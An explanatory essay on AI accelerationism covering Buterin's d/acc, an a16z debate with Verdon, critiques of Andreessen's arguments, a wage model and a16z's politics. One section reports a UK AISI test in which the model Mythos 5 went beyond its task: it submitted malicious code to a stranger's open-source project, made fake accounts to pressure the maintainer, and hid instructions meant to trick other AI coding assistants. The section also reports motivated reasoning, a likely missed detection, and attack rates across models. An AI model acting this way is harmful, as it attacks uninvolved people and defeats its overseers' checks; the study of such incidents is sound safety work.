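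Buterin has a political reason for preferring defence. He argues that when attack is easy, people need a powerful protector, who may become a tyrant, whereas small communities can look after themselves when defence is easy. *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (Buterin, 2025), the Chinese translation of a follow-up essay, gives as examples democratic Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia where people long lived beyond the reach of states, and contrasts both with the lords and castles of feudal Europe.

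This makes him wary of some safety measures too. Ten days before the essay came out, OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman, using powers meant to keep the company's mission ahead of profit. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2023), Buterin complained that the arrangement put power in "an undemocratic and unaccountable board of five people".

D/acc is difficult to practise because many technologies help both attackers and defenders. An AI system that finds flaws in software is defensive if the software's owner runs it first, and offensive if a thief does. Somebody has to judge which uses will come first, and investors have no particular reason to care. Some have tried to fund d/acc companies anyway. When the careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed Buterin about the idea on its podcast, it also advertised a d/acc programme for new founders. The organisers would pay participants' living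 expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

### The debate between Verdon and Buterin

The two men debated on a16z's cryptocurrency show on 25 March 2026, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of the firm's cryptocurrency arm, and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, joined the 98-minute debate. a16z reran it on *The a16z Show* on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

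In the notes, a16z crypto describes e/acc as pushing progress forward as quickly as possible, and d/acc as accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. The notes list the topics in order but don't attribute particular arguments to either man. Their publications elsewhere are a better guide to why they disagree.

The discussion covered thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation for about 21 minutes before the segment on "the core disagreement". This suited Verdon, whose argument starts with those topics. The question for the whole episode was whether anyone can steer acceleration. If Verdon is right that progress comes from a process too complicated to direct, attempts to steer it will mostly destroy useful variety. Buterin's best evidence against this is that people have already steered a good deal of technology, for instance by paying for vaccines and making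 encryption standard on the web.

The participants discussed concentrated power and surveillance as among the main risks. Verdon and Buterin have published fairly similar views on concentrated power. Verdon told Lex Fridman that fear of AI could be used as a pretext to concentrate control of it, and Buterin dislikes any plan that relies on one trusted company or government. Both want people to be able to run AI themselves, and the debate included an 18-minute segment on open source, open hardware and local intelligence (AI that runs on a person's own machine).

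They differ over whether spreading AI widely is enough. An accelerationist expects many competing systems to keep one another in check. Buterin has worried, including in his 80,000 Hours interview, that one leader might pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter. If AI helps build better AI, a small lead could grow, and competition would then produce the monopoly both men fear. Open source makes that less likely only if the best systems are open or the open ones stay close behind.

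The segment on whether to slow AI down lasted eight minutes. Verdon's theory offers little support for a pause, since people who keep going gain on those who stop. Buterin has been more open to one. For the 2023 essay, he ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let a single group monopolise it. The group varied from a company to a government to an international body, and delay won every time. His followers don't represent the public, and he didn't offer the accelerationists' preferred option of no delay and no monopoly. But the polls show that many people who like technology would accept a long wait to avoid a monopoly.

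In the 2025 follow-up, Buterin went further and described how a temporary slowdown might work. Large AI chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies, which could withhold it in an emergency to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He would first try making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems do, and would have the chip scheme ready in case liability proved too weak. The plan answers the complaint that a pause would have to last forever. But rival governments would still have to agree to it, and it would give a few bodies a kind of control that Buterin would distrust in most other settings.

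The participants also discussed how people can stay relevant as AI systems become more powerful. This question is wider than Andreessen's about jobs, because a person might have an income and still have no say in anything important. In the 2023 essay Buterin imagines a friendly superintelligence that looks after people as pets, and he doesn't want that future even if it is comfortable. He would rather people kept up by working closely with machines, eventually through devices that connect computers to the brain. E/acc's founders also expect people and machines to merge or intelligence to leave biology behind, but under their theory they have less reason to object if people fall behind. The two men disagree here about values, so better forecasts wouldn't settle the question.

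The last long segment, of more than 14 minutes, was about cryptocurrency as a "trust layer between humans and AI". The idea is a serious one, since cryptographic records could help people check who controls an AI agent and what it has permission to do. Buterin, Lazzarin and a16z's cryptocurrency arm are also in the cryptocurrency business.

### Who else has been a guest

Lazzarin was not a neutral host, as he has also made an episode called *The Case Against an AI Pause* with Theo Jaffee, one of a16z's presenters. That left Buterin to argue for caution in the debate. Buterin also wants most technology to move faster, so this was a real disagreement between two kinds of accelerationist.

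Across its shows, a16z has been more open than that. At least four guests have publicly disagreed with an important part of the accelerationist case, though that is a small number for a show that releases five episodes a week. They are Buterin, Labenz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2023 Patel had published a rebuttal of Andreessen's June essay, and when he came on the show, the topics a16z listed included whether AI will replace or complement human labour. Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a wide audience to the risk of extinction from AI, appeared in an episode that a16z called *How Should We Navigate Superintelligence?*

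Critics invited onto the shows don't always debate acceleration. When Labenz returned to talk to Torenberg in October 2025, this time on a16z's own show, they mainly discussed whether AI progress had stalled and what a good future with AI might look like (Labenz and Torenberg, 2025, *Is AI Slowing Down?*).

People at a16z have also kept making Andreessen's case. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive who advises the firm, has appeared in an episode called *AI Safety Language Is Destroying the Debate*. In another episode, about whether AI needs new rules, a16z listed the precautionary principle, competition with China and the argument that existing laws may cover many of the risks. Andreessen had raised all three in 2023.

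Some guests who are neither critics nor a16z partners have described dangers that the 2023 episodes barely touched. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, discussed what happens when AI systems find security flaws faster than people can fix them (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026). This is the problem d/acc is supposed to solve. Buterin had returned that May in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) and talked about "sanctuary technology", his term for systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom to act.

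## The main objections and the evidence since 2023

Andreessen's critics mostly accept that AI could do a great deal of good. Point Nine, another venture capital firm, published a reply a week after the June 2023 essay. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* agrees completely with his list of benefits, but objects that he then psychoanalyses people who worry about AI instead of answering them. Point Nine also invests in AI start-ups, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want the technology held back.

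### Whether AI has to be alive to be dangerous

Andreessen's "category error" argument is that AI won't try to kill anyone because it isn't alive and so wants nothing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered in 2023 that pursuing a goal requires neither life nor desire. A chess program has no wish to win, but it will take a queen whenever that improves its position. Developers train language models in a loosely similar way, repeatedly adjusting them to score better on some measure. Patel also pointed out that disasters don't require bad intentions, since the people who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down.

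The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, found a contradiction in it. Andreessen calls AI tutors "infinitely compassionate" when listing AI's benefits but treats AI as mere code when discussing its dangers. Andreessen could fairly reply that he meant only that a tutor can behave patiently without feeling anything. But the same reasoning supports Patel's point that a system can behave ruthlessly without feeling anything.

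Jacobs also questions Andreessen's appeal to past moral panics. Andreessen cites the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old warnings about new technology, and Jacobs asks where in it he could find the people who correctly predicted bad outcomes. A collection of failed warnings can't show how often warnings fail. Jacobs also notices that Andreessen calls impugning his opponents' motives insufficient, which suggests that it is still necessary. He followed one of Andreessen's links for people "paid to attack AI" and found Stanford researchers who had reported benefits as well as concerns.

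Andreessen has a better defence than his argument about life. A chess program does not plan for anything outside chess, and the chatbots of early 2023 mostly answered a question and stopped. His critics claimed that later systems would pursue aims in the outside world that nobody had given them, but they offered mostly thought experiments, so it was reasonable to ask them for a testable hypothesis.

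### What Mythos 5 did in a British test

AI agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI had given several models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player must steal a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on and ran the models without some of their usual safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July 2026 and contained the problem within about an hour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs, out of 43 by its own model, Claude Mythos 5, in which the model acted this way against real people or organisations.

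In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means attacking a target through software it may use. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. Nobody had asked for any of this. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) reported that the attack caused no real-world harm.

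Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, the incident is much less worrying. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the run from just before the model submitted the code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). On a long task, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, saying that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

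The clarifications did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. But once it had about four clarifications, it said more than half the time, when the researchers stopped to ask, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, attacks fell to 3 of 25 replays. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked.

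Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that finish their tasks, but they had too little information about the training to confirm it.

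They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, to see whether the behaviour was peculiar to one incident.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
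| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, while the attack rate of OpenAI's models rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. Both trends are hard to interpret. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring because the model mainly cited practical obstacles as its reason for holding back.

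These experiments answer Andreessen's charge that nobody offers a testable hypothesis, at least for harmful conduct. The researchers could test whether a model would attack an uninvolved person to finish a task, and the result could have been negative, as it was for Opus 5.5. Fake accounts are much less extreme than the hitman Andreessen mentioned when he told Ben Thompson what would change his mind, but they are devious, and no person decided to create them.

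The evidence that AI could cause extinction is much weaker. Mythos 5 was pursuing a task people had set, with no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or gain power, and people stopped it quickly. Andreessen could still correctly say that it was only code. To cause extinction, a system would have to do vastly more damage and keep going while people tried to stop it. AISI's experiments covered only cybersecurity tasks and didn't test whether a system could do this.

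Järviniemi and colleagues do give a reason to worry about detection. They cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident in its own testing, in which one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the attack because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

### Whether wages will rise

Andreessen's argument about jobs relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people can find work even when a machine is better at everything. One can accept this principle and still doubt that wages will rise. Suppose a worker can make 10 reports or 2 designs in a day, and an AI system can make 1,000 of either. Each report means forgoing a fifth of a design if the worker makes it, and a whole design if the AI does. The worker therefore has a comparative advantage in reports, and the AI's owner will gain by buying them from the worker if there are enough designs for the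 AI to make.

But suppose the AI costs $100 a day to run. It can make 10 reports for $1, so customers won't pay the worker much more than $1 for the same 10. If customers can buy from either, the limit on the wage is

highest daily wage = (worker's daily output / AI's daily output) × AI's daily cost

which here is (10 / 1,000) × $100 = $1. Making designs would bring in only 20 cents. Comparative advantage tells the worker which job to choose, but it doesn't guarantee that the job pays enough to live on. High employment could mean everyone working for a dollar a day.

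His best reply is that prices would fall too. If everything became 100 times cheaper, $1 would buy what $100 used to buy, and the worker would lose nothing. But some things wouldn't become much cheaper. Suppose the worker used to earn $100 a day and spend $60 on goods and $40 on rent. The goods might now cost 60 cents, but AI can't make more land in a city, and the owners of AI may be bidding for the same land. If the rent stayed anywhere near $40, the worker couldn't pay it on a wage of $1.

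Workers are better protected when computing power is scarce. If customers bid the price of the AI up to $10,000 a day, the limit on the worker's wage would rise to $100. Andreessen discussed a "coming supply crunch in compute" on the Latent Space podcast, according to a16z. But a shortage also encourages companies to build more chips, and the limit falls again as AI gets cheaper.

The limit applies only where AI can do the whole job. If a person has to check the reports, or customers insist on dealing with a person, AI may make that person's time more valuable. This is closer to the case Andreessen made in his 2026 interview with Rogan, where he described AI as augmenting people's thinking more than replacing them. The licensing rules he complained about in his conversation with Tyler Cowen, which a16z published, can also hold wages up, because AI can't undercut human doctors if it isn't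 allowed to practise medicine.

In an episode of *The a16z Show* that StationLM transcribed, Andreessen also predicted that close to 99% of AI's economic value will go to the people who use it. Even if he is right about the total, some people will end up worse off. A bookkeeper who loses a salary, for example, might gain only a little from hundreds of cheaper products.

Economic statistics are a slow way to settle the argument. If AI had already taken over all the work of 1.5 million American office jobs, or roughly 1% of US employment, the gain in productivity would be small enough to miss. A fall in office hiring would be hard to attribute to AI too, because employers hire less when interest rates rise, and US job openings were already falling in the second half of 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out. Strong growth wouldn't prove Andreessen right either, since building data centres can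 add to GDP even if they turn out to be useless.

### Who the bootleggers are

Andreessen uses "bootleggers" for AI executives who would profit from regulation, and critics reply that a16z profits from the lack of regulation. Below its write-up of the Latent Space interview, a16z lists announcements of its investments in TypeSafe AI and in Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent. The firm has also invested in much larger AI companies, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

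The firm answers that it defends small companies against big ones. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, which they term "Little Tech". They warn again of regulatory capture and promise to support politicians who help start-ups and oppose those who don't, regardless of their party or their positions on other issues.

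Later that month, in a podcast on a16z's YouTube channel, the founders explained why they were backing Donald Trump for president. Techdirt, a blog about technology policy, quotes them reading out Trump's promise to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Horowitz said that regulating AI in advance was like outlawing cars because somebody might build one that went 500 miles an hour and that nobody could control. He thought the government should regulate problems once they started happening. By that standard, the AISI incident at least deserves a regulator's attention, though AISI itself responded by tightening its security and monitoring.

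The firm has since spent heavily on politics. In August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections). The group opposes strict state rules on AI and started with more than $100 million in commitments from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers. In 2026 it paid for advertisements against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety law.

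In June 2026 Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt that the founders had never really cared about AI policy. By then Trump's government had made Anthropic turn off two models, one of them Mythos 5, and OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. Masnick considered this worse than anything the founders had accused Biden of planning, but found that they hadn't objected to it. He concluded that they had wanted access to power all along, and noted how much of the 2024 podcast they spent complaining that Biden wouldn't meet them and describing a three-hour dinner with Trump.

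The quotations show that access mattered to them. Their silence is weak evidence of what they believed two years earlier, because investors have good reasons not to quarrel with a government that can switch off their companies' products. But it does cast doubt on their promise to judge politicians on this one issue.

The defence of start-ups still has some merit. A rule that costs every AI company $5 million a year would put most ten-person companies out of business but barely affect Microsoft. Fear of a few firms controlling AI is also reasonable, and Vitalik Buterin shares it. But legislators can exempt small companies, and a16z has fought rules aimed at big ones. In 2024 it opposed a California bill, SB 1047, whose safety duties applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The firm said the bill would still hurt start-ups, because large developers might stop releasing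 open models for them to build on. That could be true, but it is a much less direct threat than the one in *The Little Tech Agenda*. Masnick also points out that Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest incumbents.

None of this refutes Andreessen's arguments. The wage example comes out the same whoever does the arithmetic, and a16z's profits don't affect how often Mythos 5 attacked. The firm's interests matter more when people have to take its word for something, such as a prediction that a particular bill would ruin the start-ups it has invested in.
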